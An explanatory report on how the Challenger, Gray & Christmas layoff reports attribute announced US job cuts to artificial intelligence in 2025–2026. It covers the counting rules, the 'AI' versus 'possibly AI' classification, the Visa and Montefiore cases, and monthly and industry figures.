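# Job cuts attributed to AI in the Challenger layoff reports, 2025–2026

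## What does the Challenger report count?

The Challenger report counts the job cuts that US employers announce each month. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, compiles it from public announcements and press coverage, and sorts the cuts by industry, state and the reason the employer gave. Artificial intelligence has been one of those reasons since 2023. The firm attributed 54,836 cuts to AI in 2025 and 142,393 from January to November 2026. It defines a job cut more loosely than most headlines suggest, which affects what these figures can show about AI.

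### The firm and its report

James E. Challenger founded the first outplacement firm in the country in 1966, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *About us*. Outplacement is job-search help for dismissed workers that their former employer pays for, so the firm's customers are companies that are laying people off. The firm had 27 offices, more than 300 employees and over 10,000 job seekers a year, according to its obituary of the founder, *James E. Challenger, Founder of Outplacement* (2019).

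The obituary also dates the layoff report to 1993, but the table of annual totals in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *July 2026 Challenger Report* (2026) starts in 1989. The firm presumably compiled the earliest years later, at least partly by estimate. The 1992 total has an asterisk and is exactly 500,000. The figures for its last two quarters, 151,849 and 151,850, match what you get by subtracting the first two quarters from that total and halving the remainder. Comparisons that reach back to the early 1990s are therefore shaky. From 1993 on, the annual totals range from 321,970 in 2021 to 2,304,755 in 2020, the first year of the pandemic.

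The firm usually publishes its report just before the government's monthly employment report. Statistical Ideas (2014), a blog by a former trader, attributed the attention the firm's report gets to anticipation of the official number and to the firm's marketing skill. Investors may pay it little attention. O'Reilly's *Corporate Layoff Announcements*, an entry from an older handbook of economic indicators, rates the market's sensitivity to the report as low. The market columnist Guilfoyle (2025) wrote in *This Jobs Number Is Usually Ignored. Now It's Cause for Concern* that the report goes unnoticed most months.

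The autumn of 2025 was an exception because a government shutdown had stopped the official statistics. Private data had to stand in for them, as Marketplace's *October layoffs hit 20-year high, warning sign or routine reset?* (2025) explained. When the firm reported 153,074 announced cuts for October, bond prices rose and stocks fell the same morning, according to Yardeni QuickTakes' *Challenging The Challenger Report*.

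### Where the announcements come from

Outside descriptions of the report's sources don't agree. CME Group (2026), which runs futures exchanges and publishes notes on economic releases, describes the report as a count based on mass layoff data from state labor departments. The O'Reilly handbook says it counts layoffs at public companies. Both descriptions are too narrow. In July 2026 Challenger recorded the elimination of 12 nursing positions, too few for a mass layoff, at Montefiore, an unlisted hospital system in the Bronx. Its account of the case draws on a press release from the nurses' union, a local news article and a software vendor's website.

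The firm seems to use any public source, including company statements and filings, news reports, union releases, government announcements and notices to the states. Its January and August 2026 releases don't give a full list of sources or a minimum size for a cut. There may be no minimum, since the chemical industry's total for June 2026 is only one job.

The state notices are called WARN notices, after the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act. US law requires many employers to file one before a large layoff or closure. Layoff Alert's *WARN Act Layoffs vs Initial Unemployment Claims* gives the notice period as 60 days. These filings are much more concrete than a press release. For example, *List of companies laying off employees in December* (Blake, 2026) describes one that covers 803 workers at Dreyer's Grand Ice Cream in Laurel, Maryland, effective December 20.

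### What an announced job cut is

The Challenger report counts announced job cuts, which are positions that employers say they will eliminate. CME Group (2025) notes that the count can include open positions that an employer abolishes and hiring plans that it withdraws, and that a cut may happen immediately, later, or never if circumstances change. It also warns that the report doesn't separate layoffs from attrition, in which an employer doesn't replace people who leave. A company can therefore carry out an announced cut of 500 jobs without laying anyone off.

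The usual source for actual dismissals is the government's Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS). Each month the Bureau of Labor Statistics asks a sample of employers how many people they hired and how many left, and uses the answers to estimate layoffs and discharges, among other things, for the whole economy. The estimates cover small layoffs that the press never reports, but the survey does not record why people were laid off.

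Announced cuts also differ from a fall in employment, which is a net figure. Employment changes by the number of people hired minus the number who quit, retired or lost a job. Unemployment counts people who have no work and are looking for it, so it excludes a dismissed worker who retires or goes straight into another job. These measures can move in different directions. In November 2026 employers announced 75,321 cuts, while Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reported a net loss of 6,000 jobs and a fall in the unemployment rate to 4%. In October employers had announced 43,994 cuts, and employment had grown by 165,000. These figures are compatible because a company that announces a thousand cuts in November may dismiss no one until spring, and other companies hire in the meantime.

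News reports often describe planned job cuts as if they had already happened. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), a reprint from The Hill, says employers "shed 75,321 jobs" that month. A year earlier, The Washington Times (2025) reported that companies "have cut more than 1 million jobs", although the firm had added up eleven months of planned cuts.

Announced job cuts help predict actual layoffs, up to a point. *Layoff Announcements* (2026), a post on the economics blog Econbrowser, adjusted the quarterly Challenger totals for seasonal swings, left out the pandemic, and ran a Granger causality test against JOLTS. The test checks whether past announcements improve a prediction of layoffs beyond what past layoffs already give. Despite its name, it doesn't establish cause. The announcements did improve the prediction, at the 1% significance level. This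 is decent evidence that announcements in total help predict layoffs, but not that any one announcement or reason for cutting does. A companion Econbrowser post, *The Layoff Announcement-Labor Force Ratio and Recessions, 1989-2025* (2026), found that spikes in announcements do not reliably come before recessions. Single months are even weaker evidence. Yardeni QuickTakes pointed out that an estimate of weekly new unemployment claims for late October 2025 fell from 231,000 to about 218,000, in the month when employers announced 153,074 cuts.

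### The counting rules

The firm prints its rules as short notes under its tables, and there are only a few of them.

Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026), the January release that completed the 2025 figures, explains that some reductions are workers who will take early retirement offers or "other special considerations" to leave. The count therefore includes people who accept money to leave as well as people who had no choice. The firm also has a separate reason called "Voluntary Severance/Buyouts", which covered 1,295 cuts in 2025 and 9,819 in the first seven months of 2026.

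According to another note, in the July 2026 report, the firm "records the announced figure" when an employer gives a range or spreads a reduction over several years. The firm counts the whole planned reduction in the month of the announcement. The note does not specify which end of a range counts as the announced figure.

The firm lists a cut at either the layoff site or the corporate headquarters, depending on the announcement. A state's figure can therefore include jobs that will be lost in other states.

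One announcement from November 2026 shows how much these rules can matter. Morningstar's *P&G to Cut Up to 30% of Product-Supply Workers Amid Automation Push* (2026) reports that Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, plans to eliminate 20% to 30% of its product-supply jobs by 2030, including contractors. The company had earlier put its workforce in these areas at 52,000 people in 35 countries, according to Trend's *Procter & Gamble will bis 2030 durch Jobabbau 10 Mrd. sparen* (2026), which implies 10,400 to 15,600 job cuts. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026), the firm's own release for the month, does not give the number it counted for Procter & Gamble. But it lists 15,790 cuts in Ohio, where the company has its headquarters, up from 1,380 a year before and the most of any state. It also lists 16,807 cuts in consumer products, the most of any industry. Challenger most likely counted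 the top of the range and assigned all of it to Ohio. If so, about a fifth of the national total for November is the upper bound of a four-year plan, and many of the jobs are outside Ohio or even outside the United States.

The firm also does not seem to revise its counts when employers later shrink or drop their plans. The O'Reilly handbook lists the series as never revised, and Guilfoyle complains that it has no follow-through. The August release still showed the 108,435 cuts originally reported for January 2026.

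The series is also not seasonally adjusted, although employers announce more cuts at some times of year than at others. Since 1989, they have announced an average of 207,756 cuts in the first quarter and 176,025 in the third. Month-to-month comparisons can therefore be misleading. In its headline for November 2026, the firm reported a 71% rise from October, while the rise from November 2025 was 6%.

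### What the count misses

Most layoffs never make the news, and the Challenger count leans heavily towards organisations large enough for a reporter, a regulator or a union to notice. Axios' *October layoffs hit 22-year high as labor market wobbles, Challenger says* (2025) reports that nearly 450 companies were behind the October 2025 total, the most of any month that year to that point. That is about 340 jobs per company, in an economy with millions of employers. CME Group adds that the count leaves out jobs that employers eliminate in small batches over a longer period, so a company that cuts ten jobs a month for a year may never appear, while one that announces all 120 cuts at once will.

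The total also excludes unannounced decisions not to hire. A withdrawn hiring plan can count if the employer announces it as a cut, but usually a manager just leaves a vacant post empty or never asks for a new position that a growing team would once have needed. This is a serious gap because AI's effects may show up first in hiring, and reading announcements more carefully would not close it.

### How one policy can dominate a year

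In 2025 the report attributed more cuts to "DOGE Actions" than to any other reason. This is the firm's label for reductions to the federal workforce and its contractors under the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting drive. It accounted for 293,753 of the year's 1,206,374 announced cuts, or 24%. A separate category, "DOGE Downstream Impact", added 20,976 cuts at private and nonprofit organisations that had lost federal money. Nearly all the DOGE cuts came early in the year. The firm counted 279,445 government cuts in the first quarter and 28,722 in the other nine months. Under the location rule, 303,778 of the year's cuts were assigned to the District of Columbia, though most federal employees work elsewhere.

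Taking the federal cuts out changes the picture of both years.

| Comparison | Earlier period | Later period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 to 2025, all cuts | 761,358 | 1,206,374 | +58% |
| 2024 to 2025, without DOGE Actions | 761,358 | 912,621 | +20% |
| January–November, 2025 to 2026, all cuts | 1,170,821 | 692,510 | −41% |
| January–November, 2025 to 2026, without the government sector | 862,730 | 668,716 | −22% |

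Announced job cuts outside the federal government were high in 2025, but far below the headline total. Roughly half of the apparent improvement in 2026 is due to the DOGE cuts not being repeated. The improvement outside government was even smaller in the early months. CME Group (2026) calculated that, excluding government, cuts from January to April totaled 289,330, against 320,266 a year earlier, and judged the underlying pace to be similar.

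Percentages by reason have the same weakness. Excluding DOGE Actions from the 2025 total raises the share of every other reason, including AI, by about a third, even though the number of cuts attributed to each stays the same.

### Does the firm's business give grounds for doubt?

Challenger, Gray & Christmas sells services to employers that lay people off. Its monthly report advertises the firm by putting its name in the news, and large numbers make that advertising more effective. Yardeni QuickTakes called the firm's October 2025 headline "somewhat sensational" because it led with "job cuts surpass 1 million", a running total, when the figure for the month was 153,074.

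There is little sign that this interest distorts the count, though. The firm gives months with few cuts the same prominence. Its January 2026 headline was that job cuts had fallen to the lowest level in 17 months, and in August it announced that layoffs had plunged. The same January release corrected an earlier report that had mistakenly compared eleven months of 2025 with all twelve of 2024. The mistake had understated the increase as 54% instead of 62%, whereas a firm trying to frighten people would have reason to overstate it. The underlying announcements are also mostly public, so inventing them would be risky.

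The better reason for caution is that Challenger's releases give totals without listing the announcements behind them. An outsider can find the Procter & Gamble plan, but has to guess how many job cuts Challenger recorded for it and what reason Challenger assigned. To assign a reason, Challenger's staff also have to interpret what the employer said, rather than just copy a figure.

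## How does a job cut come to be recorded as AI?

Challenger records a job cut as AI when the employer ties it to artificial intelligence in its announcement. The firm's staff read the announcement, decide which reason the employer gave and enter the jobs in one row of the "Job Cuts by Reason" table. The table reflects what employers say and is not an independent measure of what drove each cut (Human Resources Director, *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts*, 2026). The AI row also includes jobs that companies cut to pay for AI. The firm seems to have published only one short rule for choosing between rows, so outsiders have to work out the rest from its tables and the few cases it has explained.

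Challenger's own wording has not always been accurate. In January 2026 Blumenfeld described AI as "responsible for" 54,836 announced layoff plans in 2025. Blumenfeld used the accurate wording in the release for March, writing that companies had "referenced AI" for the same 54,836.

### From the announcement to the table

Challenger's table of reasons for job cuts is older than its AI row. Bloomberg Law's *Job Cuts From AI Are Just Beginning, Challenger Report Suggests* (2023) noted that the firm had long printed its top reasons, and that AI seemed to be among them for the first time in the report for May 2023, with some 3,900 cuts. All of them were at technology companies, according to a CNN story reproduced on the page for Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *May 2023 Layoffs Jump on Tech, Retail, Auto* (2023). This was the first time the firm had a row for AI, though the New York Post, on the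 same page, took it to be the first time anyone had blamed the technology for unemployment. Any earlier cuts in which AI played a part are counted under other reasons.

Challenger records each job cut under one reason. If an employer gives no explanation, the jobs go into a row called "No Reason Provided", which held 21,918 cuts in 2025. The 25 rows for January to July 2026 add up to exactly the number of cuts announced in those months, 477,033, and the rows for 2025 add up to that year's total of 1,206,374. If Challenger counted the same job under both AI and weak demand, the sums would be too high. Its releases don't rule out splitting an announcement between reasons, with 600 of 1,000 jobs in one row and 400 in another.

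Challenger has published no rule for classifying cuts when an employer gives several reasons, but the November 2026 figures strongly suggest that it can count them under AI. Procter & Gamble named AI among the reasons for its plan to shrink its product-supply workforce, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026), and Challenger attributed 20,992 cuts to AI that month. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer and usual spokesman, said the companies citing AI were technology companies, consumer product makers and insurers. Those three industries announced 29,467 cuts, according to the figures in Blumenfeld. Without Procter & Gamble's 10,400 to 15,600, at most 19,067 remain, fewer than the AI total even if all of them were AI cuts. So unless other industries contributed thousands, Challenger put most or all of the Procter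 & Gamble plan under AI.

### The neighbouring rows

AI competes with several broader reasons and with two rows for other new technology.

| Reason in the Challenger table | 2025 | January–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Market/Economic Conditions | 253,206 | 90,075 |
| Closing | 191,480 | 84,630 |
| Restructuring | 133,611 | 57,476 |
| Cost-Cutting | 81,392 | 34,702 |
| Artificial Intelligence | 54,836 | 112,713 |
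| Technological Update (possibly AI) | 20,219 | 12 |
| Technological Update (automation) | no such row | 1,353 |

The reasons Challenger lists for job cuts are of different kinds, so one cut can fit several of them. Market conditions are an outside pressure, cost-cutting is a goal, restructuring is something managers do, and closing means that a store, unit or department shuts. Suppose a bank shuts a call centre because a chatbot now answers most of the calls, and tells investors that this will save money. The jobs could reasonably go under Closing, Restructuring, Cost-Cutting or Artificial Intelligence. Challenger's staff must have some way of deciding, but they have not published an order of priority.

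The firm's commentary also mixes the categories. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report October 2025* (2025) attributes 50,437 cuts to cost-cutting and 31,039 to AI, and describes the AI cuts as companies continuing to "restructure and automate", although restructuring has its own row in the table. For April 2026, Blumenfeld listed 9,295 cuts under voluntary severance and buyouts, which describes how the jobs were cut rather than why. Some of those employers may have been making room for AI, but the table can't show this.

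The automation row is new in 2026, and the firm doesn't seem to have defined it. Judging by the name, it covers cuts attributed to machinery and software that nobody involved calls AI. In 2025, the firm listed automation among the challenges facing the warehousing industry but had no row for it, and probably counted some of these cuts under "possibly AI". Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report June 2025* (2025) described technological updates as including changes related to automation and AI.

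In practice, the distinction between automation and AI seems slight. Commenting on November 2026, Andy Challenger said employers were tying "AI and automation" to long-term plans, as if they were one thing. If Procter & Gamble's plan is in the AI row, as the arithmetic suggests, mentioning AI somewhere in an automation plan may be enough for its job cuts to be counted as AI.

### Visa and Montefiore

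The only written rule for recording a job cut as AI is in the July 2026 report. Challenger, Gray & Christmas explained two decisions there because they showed how ambiguous the AI label can be.

Visa, the payments company, said that it would cut 7% of its jobs as part of an efficiency drive and that AI would reshape work. Challenger recorded the cuts under AI and called the case straightforward. It was straightforward by Challenger's own standard, because Visa had named AI as part of the reason. But Challenger's account of the announcement doesn't identify any task that AI had taken over. Visa was describing a future change, so at least some of the cuts may be anticipatory, meaning that Visa made them because it expects AI to do the work later.

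Montefiore, the Bronx hospital system, eliminated the jobs of 12 utilization review nurses, who check whether a patient's care is medically necessary, after adopting software from the company Datavant. The nurses' union, the New York State Nurses Association, responded with a class-action grievance. In a press release, it accused Montefiore of using AI software to replace people. If that was true, the nurses' new contract would require the hospital to meet with union leaders. Hospital leaders told the news site Gothamist that the union's description was "misleading".

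Challenger's staff then looked at Datavant's website, where the company advertises AI tools and software that processes ordinary language. They still didn't know which product the hospital was using, and they filed the 12 jobs under "Technological Update (possibly AI)". According to the report, Challenger uses that category when a company gives new technology as the main reason for layoffs and alludes to AI without directly tying it to the cuts.

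Montefiore doesn't fit the rule very well, because the rule is about what a company states, and the union, not the hospital, brought up AI. The firm's account also doesn't quote the hospital naming new technology as its main reason. Apparently a third party's claim, together with a vendor's marketing, can put a cut in the "possibly AI" row, but not in the AI row if the employer disputes it.

The evidence that software took over particular jobs is arguably better at Montefiore than at Visa. Montefiore's case involves a named vendor, a specific task and 12 identified posts, though it remains unclear which of the vendor's products the hospital uses and whether it runs on AI. The evidence at Visa is a statement about efficiency. Yet the AI total includes Visa's cuts but not the nurses' jobs, because the category depends on how openly the employer names AI. Andy Challenger said that if the Montefiore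 software does run on AI, the case is an example of AI leading to job loss. Before the Montefiore case, the firm's data contained only one health care announcement attributed to AI, 39 cuts at a California telehealth provider in October 2025.

Employers sometimes contradict themselves about whether AI contributed to a job cut. Constantz (2024) reported in *Over 4,000 workers have lost their jobs to AI since May* that the chief executive of UPS had said new technologies, including AI, helped make the delivery company's largest layoffs possible. A spokesperson later said that AI was not replacing workers and that executives had not explicitly connected it to the layoffs. Challenger had attributed only about 4,600 cuts to AI in the nine months up to then, probably too few to include the UPS layoffs.

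### Replaced work and redirected money

Almost from the start, the AI category has included more than jobs that AI now does. In Constantz's account of the firm's figures, companies made the 4,600 cuts either because the technology replaced tasks or to free up resources for hiring people with AI experience. The second reason is budget reallocation. A company that dismisses 100 people and hires 100 machine-learning engineers may end up with as many employees as before, but it still adds 100 cuts to the AI category.

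Constantz also mentioned Chegg, a homework-help site, and Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Both cut staff after losing customers to AI products, rather than because AI took over the employees' work. Constantz did not say whether Challenger had attributed these cuts to AI, and the firm might equally have chosen "Demand Downturn".

By 2026 companies were using the money from job cuts for more than new staff. Commenting on the April figures, when AI led all reasons with 21,490 cuts, Andy Challenger said that technology companies were often citing "AI spend and innovation" (investingLive, 2026). Whether or not AI was replacing individual jobs, he added, "the money for those roles is". A cut can therefore count as AI even if no AI system could do the job, because the company may need the salary money for computing equipment.

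Challenger's releases don't separate the cuts recorded under AI into those that happened because AI replaced the work and those that happened because the employer redirected money to AI. The number of each among the 142,393 cuts from January to November 2026 is therefore unknown from the releases. The distinction makes little difference to the person dismissed, but its absence is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the series to measure automation.

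### The shift from "possibly AI" to AI

Employers announced almost 700,000 job cuts from January to May 2025, and Challenger listed none of them under AI. It listed 75 under AI in June. Over the whole first half of the year, it listed 20,000 under "possibly AI".

The table in the June 2025 report lists 20,000 cuts for technological updates and 75 for AI in separate rows, for a combined 20,075. The rows add up to the report's total of 744,308 only if both are included. In the text of the report, however, the firm counted the 75 as part of the 20,000, writing that "of these, 75" were explicitly attributed to AI. The trade publication HR Dive repeated this.

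Andy Challenger suspected at the time that employers were hiding AI cuts behind vaguer language. In the interview that HR Dive reported, he said they were using the term "technological update" more often than over the previous decade, partly because some companies did not want press attention. A year later he said that "the messaging has swung from hedging to aggressively citing it". The table fits that description. By the end of July 2026, the AI row had 112,713 cuts for the year, and the "possibly AI" row had only the 12 Montefiore nurses.

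The 20,000 is weaker evidence of a general habit of hedging than it looks, because a number that round probably comes from one announcement. *May 2025 Job Cuts Up 47% Over Same Month Last Year* (Challenger, Gray & Christmas, 2025) already showed 20,000 in that row, and the figure was still exactly 20,000 a month later. The best candidate is UPS. *UPS ditched Amazon to be more profitable* (Ivanova, 2025) reported on April 29 that the company planned to cut 20,000 jobs. Challenger counted 22,050 cuts in warehousing that month, according to CME Group, and only 8,419 in transportation in the whole half-year, so the UPS cuts would have to be counted under warehousing.

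This is only an inference. Challenger names no company, and Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *April 2025 Job Cuts Plunge* (2025) doesn't mention technological updates among the main reasons for cuts, although it does mention tariffs, with 1,413 cuts. The UPS jobs could instead be among the 47,497 cuts that Challenger attributed to market and economic conditions in April. Service companies also announced 22,492 cuts in May, so the employer could be one of them. Whichever company it was, the "possibly AI" figure for 2025 most likely reflects one decision by Challenger's staff about one employer.

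### How much of the rise could be wording?

The simplest adjustment is to combine the "AI" and "possibly AI" rows. Together they had 75,055 cuts in 2025, compared with 54,836 for AI alone. For January to November, the AI row rose 160%, from 54,694 cuts in 2025 to 142,393 in 2026. Adding "possibly AI" raises the 2025 figure to 74,913 and hardly changes the 2026 figure (the row had 12 cuts by July). The combined increase is about 90%. Cuts that would once have been recorded as "possibly AI" can therefore explain at most about a quarter of the increase in the AI row. The share may be smaller, since some of the 2025 "possibly AI" cuts may have been ordinary automation.

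The broad rows are a bigger source of uncertainty. An employer that cited "restructuring" in early 2025 might cite "AI" in 2026 for the same kind of cut, and no adjustment to the table can correct for that. If companies had relabelled their usual cuts on a large scale, Restructuring and Cost-Cutting should have shrunk as AI grew. But their combined total rose from 81,732 cuts in the first half of 2025 to 88,879 in the first half of 2026. Market/Economic Conditions did fall, from 154,126 to 82,115. Some of that drop could be relabelling, or fewer employers may have been worried about the economy.

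The industry totals are more informative because a change of wording can't affect them. Technology companies announced 76,214 cuts in the first half of 2025 and 139,156 in the first half of 2026. Andy Challenger said in the July 2026 report that AI-related cutting had been limited outside that sector. So use of the AI label grew mostly in an industry that was announcing many more cuts, not just describing the same number differently.

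Technology companies might have cut more jobs for other reasons and then named AI as the explanation. If they had all explained layoffs as employers did in early 2025, the reports might have attributed very few cuts to AI, however many people the companies dismissed. The six-month count of 75 AI cuts was almost certainly too low, since Andy Challenger had told Constantz more than a year earlier that the firm was "certainly undercounting". Changes in how employers explain layoffs probably account for much of the rise in cuts attributed to AI, but not for the rise in technology layoffs. It would be a mistake to put a precise percentage on the effect of wording.

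Andy Challenger expects companies to become more careful about what they announce as regulation takes shape, which would make AI's effect on jobs harder to track. A fall in the number of cuts attributed to AI could then mean that employers had gone back to citing it less often.

### Does Challenger publish its coding rules or revise its labels?

No coding manual seems to be public. Apart from the rule for "possibly AI", the releases don't define the reasons, explain how staff choose when an employer gives several, or mention any check by a second person. It is also unclear whether the "possibly AI" rule was the same in 2025, before the automation row existed. Some of the shift between rows could therefore come from changes in the firm's practice rather than in what employers said.

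The firm does not appear to revise its AI totals. At the end of 2025 it had attributed 71,825 cuts to AI since 2023. Adding its running totals for 2026 gives exactly the cumulative figures it published later: 99,470 in March, 184,538 in July and 214,218 in November. The July 2026 report still listed 20,219 cuts as "possibly AI" for 2025, so the firm had made no net transfer of those cuts to the AI row.

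At least one other row has changed without an explanation. The firm attributed 67,627 cuts to restructuring from January to April 2025, but only 62,015 from January to May. The overall number of cuts for the earlier months stayed the same, so either the firm moved at least 5,612 cuts to other rows or one of the two figures was a mistake. This suggests that Challenger's staff sometimes reclassify cuts. The firm has not published a policy on when they would do this, for example if Montefiore confirmed that its new software runs on AI.

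## How many cuts have been attributed to AI?

Challenger attributed 214,218 announced job cuts to AI between May 2023 and November 2026, two-thirds of them in the first eleven months of 2026. Four of the 23 months from January 2025 to November 2026 account for 57% of the AI cuts in that period, while several months have almost none. The totals are small compared with the number of people US employers lay off in an ordinary month.

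### The series

| Period | AI-attributed cuts | All announced cuts | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (AI row from May) | 4,247 | 721,677 | 0.6% |
| 2024 | 12,742 | 761,358 | 1.7% |
| January–May 2025 | 0 | 696,309 | 0% |
| June 2025 | 75 | 47,999 | 0.2% |
| July–August 2025 | 10,300 | 148,054 | 7.0% |
| September 2025 | 7,000 | 54,064 | 12.9% |
| October 2025 | 31,039 | 153,074 | 20.3% |
| November 2025 | 6,280 | 71,321 | 8.8% |
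| December 2025 | 142 | 35,553 | 0.4% |
| **2025** | **54,836** | **1,206,374** | **4.5%** |
| January 2026 | 7,624 | 108,435 | 7.0% |
| February 2026 | 4,680 | 48,307 | 9.7% |
| March 2026 | 15,341 | 60,620 | 25.3% |
| April 2026 | 21,490 | 83,387 | 25.8% |
| May 2026 | 38,579 | 97,006 | 39.8% |
| June 2026 | 14,029 | 45,849 | 30.6% |
| July 2026 | 10,970 | 33,429 | 32.8% |
| August 2026 | 3,462 | 52,881 | 6.5% |
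| September 2026 | 3,961 | 43,281 | 9.2% |
| October 2026 | 1,265 | 43,994 | 2.9% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 75,321 | 27.9% |
| **2026 to November** | **142,393** | **692,510** | **20.6%** |

A few of these entries are differences between running totals. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *September Job Cuts Fall 37% From August* (2025) gives 17,375 AI cuts for the first nine months of 2025, 7,000 of them in September. Subtracting those 7,000 and June's 75 leaves 10,300 for July and August combined.

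The September 2026 figure can be worked out the same way. *Challenger Report August 2026* (Challenger, Gray & Christmas, 2026) puts the year's total at 116,175 at the end of August, and the total was 142,393 at the end of November. Human Resources Director gives 1,265 for October and 20,992 for November, so 3,961 remain for September. That agrees with *美国9月企业裁员人数创四年同期新低，但招聘意愿降至十五年同期低谷* (李, 2026), a Chinese report on the September figures, which puts AI at about 21% of the year's cuts to that point.

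The split between 2023 and 2024 is less certain than the other figures. Blumenfeld wrote that Challenger had attributed 71,825 cuts to AI by the end of 2025. Subtracting the 2025 total leaves 16,989 for the two earlier years combined, which equals the sum of the figures for 2023 (4,247) and 2024 (12,742). The 2023 figure also fits early press coverage, which reported some 3,900 cuts in May 2023 alone and about 4,600 by early 2024, so the total for 2023 must lie between those two numbers.

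Employers attributed 31,039 job cuts to AI in October 2025, a monthly record until May 2026, when Blumenfeld reported 38,579. October accounted for 57% of the AI cuts in 2025, but by December the monthly count had fallen to 142. May accounted for 27% of the 2026 total so far, and by October 2026 the monthly count had fallen 97% from its May level.

Cuts attributed to AI rose more than sixteenfold from October to November. Andy Challenger said AI was "back in a big way" after three quiet months. August, September and October together had 8,688 AI cuts, fewer than July alone. November's rise could not have been predicted from October's figure, and November's figure is also a poor basis for projecting a trend.

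Cuts attributed to AI from January to November rose 160% from 2025 to 2026, with all of the increase in the first half of the year. The January to June count rose from 75 to 101,743, although another 20,000 cuts in the first half of 2025 were counted separately as "possibly AI". The July to November count fell 26%, from 54,619 to 40,650. AI's share of all cuts in those later months still rose, from 13% to 16%, because employers announced far fewer cuts for other reasons.

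### Was 2025 twelve times 2023?

The stated ratio is correct or slightly low. Dividing 54,836 by the 2023 figure of 4,247 gives 12.9. Even if the 2023 figure is slightly off, the bounds from early coverage put the ratio between about 12 and 14.

The twelvefold comparison is a poor measure of growth, though. The AI row began in May 2023, so that year's figure covers eight months at most. Scaling it up to a full year wouldn't help much, because about nine-tenths of the 2023 cuts came in May. The other seven months averaged around 50 cuts each.

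The 2025 figure also depends heavily on one month. Without October, that year's total would be 23,797, and the ratio would be 5.6. A few announcements in either year can therefore halve or double the ratio.

Comparing 2025 with 2024 is better because Challenger tracked AI for the whole of both years. AI cuts in 2025 were 4.3 times the 2024 total, and cuts in the first eleven months of 2026 were 2.6 times the total for all of 2025. These increases are still very large and don't start from a tiny number, but they do depend on how willing employers were to name AI.

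AI-attributed cuts have also grown since 2023 partly because layoff announcements rose overall. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cuts Rise 5.5% Over Last Year; 38,792 in December 2024* (2025) gives 721,677 cuts for 2023. The 2025 total was more than 1.2 million. AI's share of all announced cuts rose nearly eightfold over the same period, from 0.6% to 4.5%. Excluding the DOGE cuts to the federal workforce, the 2025 share was 6.0%.

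### Rank and share

AI was the leading reason for announced cuts in each month from March to July 2026. AI's rank depends partly on how many cuts employers attribute to other reasons, so a higher rank doesn't necessarily mean more AI cuts. AI ranked first in March 2026 with 15,341 cuts but second in October 2025 with 31,039, because employers attributed 50,437 cuts to cost-cutting that October.

AI's share of job cuts can also mislead, because it can rise simply when total cuts are low. The share was 33% in July 2026 and 20% in October 2025, but July had only about a third as many AI cuts as October. July's total of 33,429 cuts was the lowest in two years.

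Outside those five months AI ranked lower. In December 2025 it was tenth. In January 2026 it ranked behind at least contract loss, economic conditions and restructuring, which together made up 73% of the month's cuts, according to CME Group. It dropped to fourth in August, when restructuring was the top reason. Market and economic conditions was the top reason from September through November, and accounted for 25,107 cuts in November, a third of the total.

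AI is probably no longer the leading reason for job cuts in 2026 as a whole, though which reason leads matters little in itself. At the end of August, AI was ahead of market and economic conditions by 116,175 cuts to 105,335, and it still led at the end of September. Adding only November's cuts to the August total for economic conditions gives 130,442, compared with 142,393 for AI. To overtake AI, economic conditions would have needed about 12,000 cuts across September and October. That is 14% of the cuts announced in those months, and economic conditions was the top reason in both.

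The more useful fact is that AI cuts rose while announced cuts as a whole fell. Total cuts from January to November were 41% lower in 2026 than in 2025, or 22% lower without the government sector. Leaving out government also changes AI's share, assuming that essentially none of the AI cuts were in government:

| January–November | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI share of all cuts | 4.7% | 20.6% | +15.9 points |
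| AI share without the government sector | 6.3% | 21.3% | +15.0 points |
| Cuts for reasons other than AI, without government | 808,036 | 526,323 | −35% |

AI's share of announced cuts still rose steeply when federal cuts are excluded. If employers outside government had announced as many non-AI cuts in 2026 as in 2025, the AI share would have been 15% instead of 21%. So somewhat more than half of the increase comes from more AI cuts, and the rest comes from fewer cuts for other reasons.

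The fall in job cuts outside government was also recent. Through August it was only 15%, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas. From September to November, employers outside government announced 161,031 cuts, 39% fewer than in the same months of 2025. The October 2025 peak makes that fall look larger.

### From technology to consumer products and insurance

Technology companies have announced 178,450 cuts in 2026 through November, more than any other industry and 26% of the total. Challenger's monthly tables give cuts by industry and by reason, but not by both together, so they don't show how many of the AI cuts were in technology. Comparing the two series does set some limits on that number. The technology figures for January, February and May are available only as a sum.

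| 2026 | AI-attributed cuts, all industries | Technology cuts, all reasons |
|---|---|---|
| January, February and May | 50,883 | 71,572 |
| March | 15,341 | 18,720 |
| April | 21,490 | 33,361 |
| June | 14,029 | 15,503 |
| July | 10,970 | 9,867 |
| August | 3,462 | 6,103 |
| September | 3,961 | 10,799 |
| October | 1,265 | 5,576 |
| November | 20,992 | 6,949 |

Technology cuts and AI-attributed cuts moved together through the summer. In March, for example, technology companies announced 18,720 cuts, according to Trading Economics' *US Job Cuts at 3-Month High*, more than three times as many as any other industry, and employers attributed 15,341 cuts to AI. This fits Andy Challenger's remark in July that AI-related cutting had been limited outside technology. In July, though, AI-attributed cuts exceeded technology cuts by 1,103, so at least that many came from other industries. Visa's cuts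 probably account for them.

Technology job cuts rose 77% from August to September, but cuts attributed to AI rose by only about 500. Even if every cut attributed to AI in September was at a technology company, 63% of the industry's cuts had some other recorded reason. In October, at least 77% did, so it would be wrong to treat all technology layoffs as AI layoffs.

In November, by contrast, AI cuts exceeded technology cuts by 14,043, so at least two-thirds of the AI cuts came from outside the technology industry. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, their highest total since at least 2012, according to Blumenfeld. Insurers announced 5,711, passing the industry's previous record of 5,459 in November 2008. One of them, Allstate, cited AI as a factor in its cuts.

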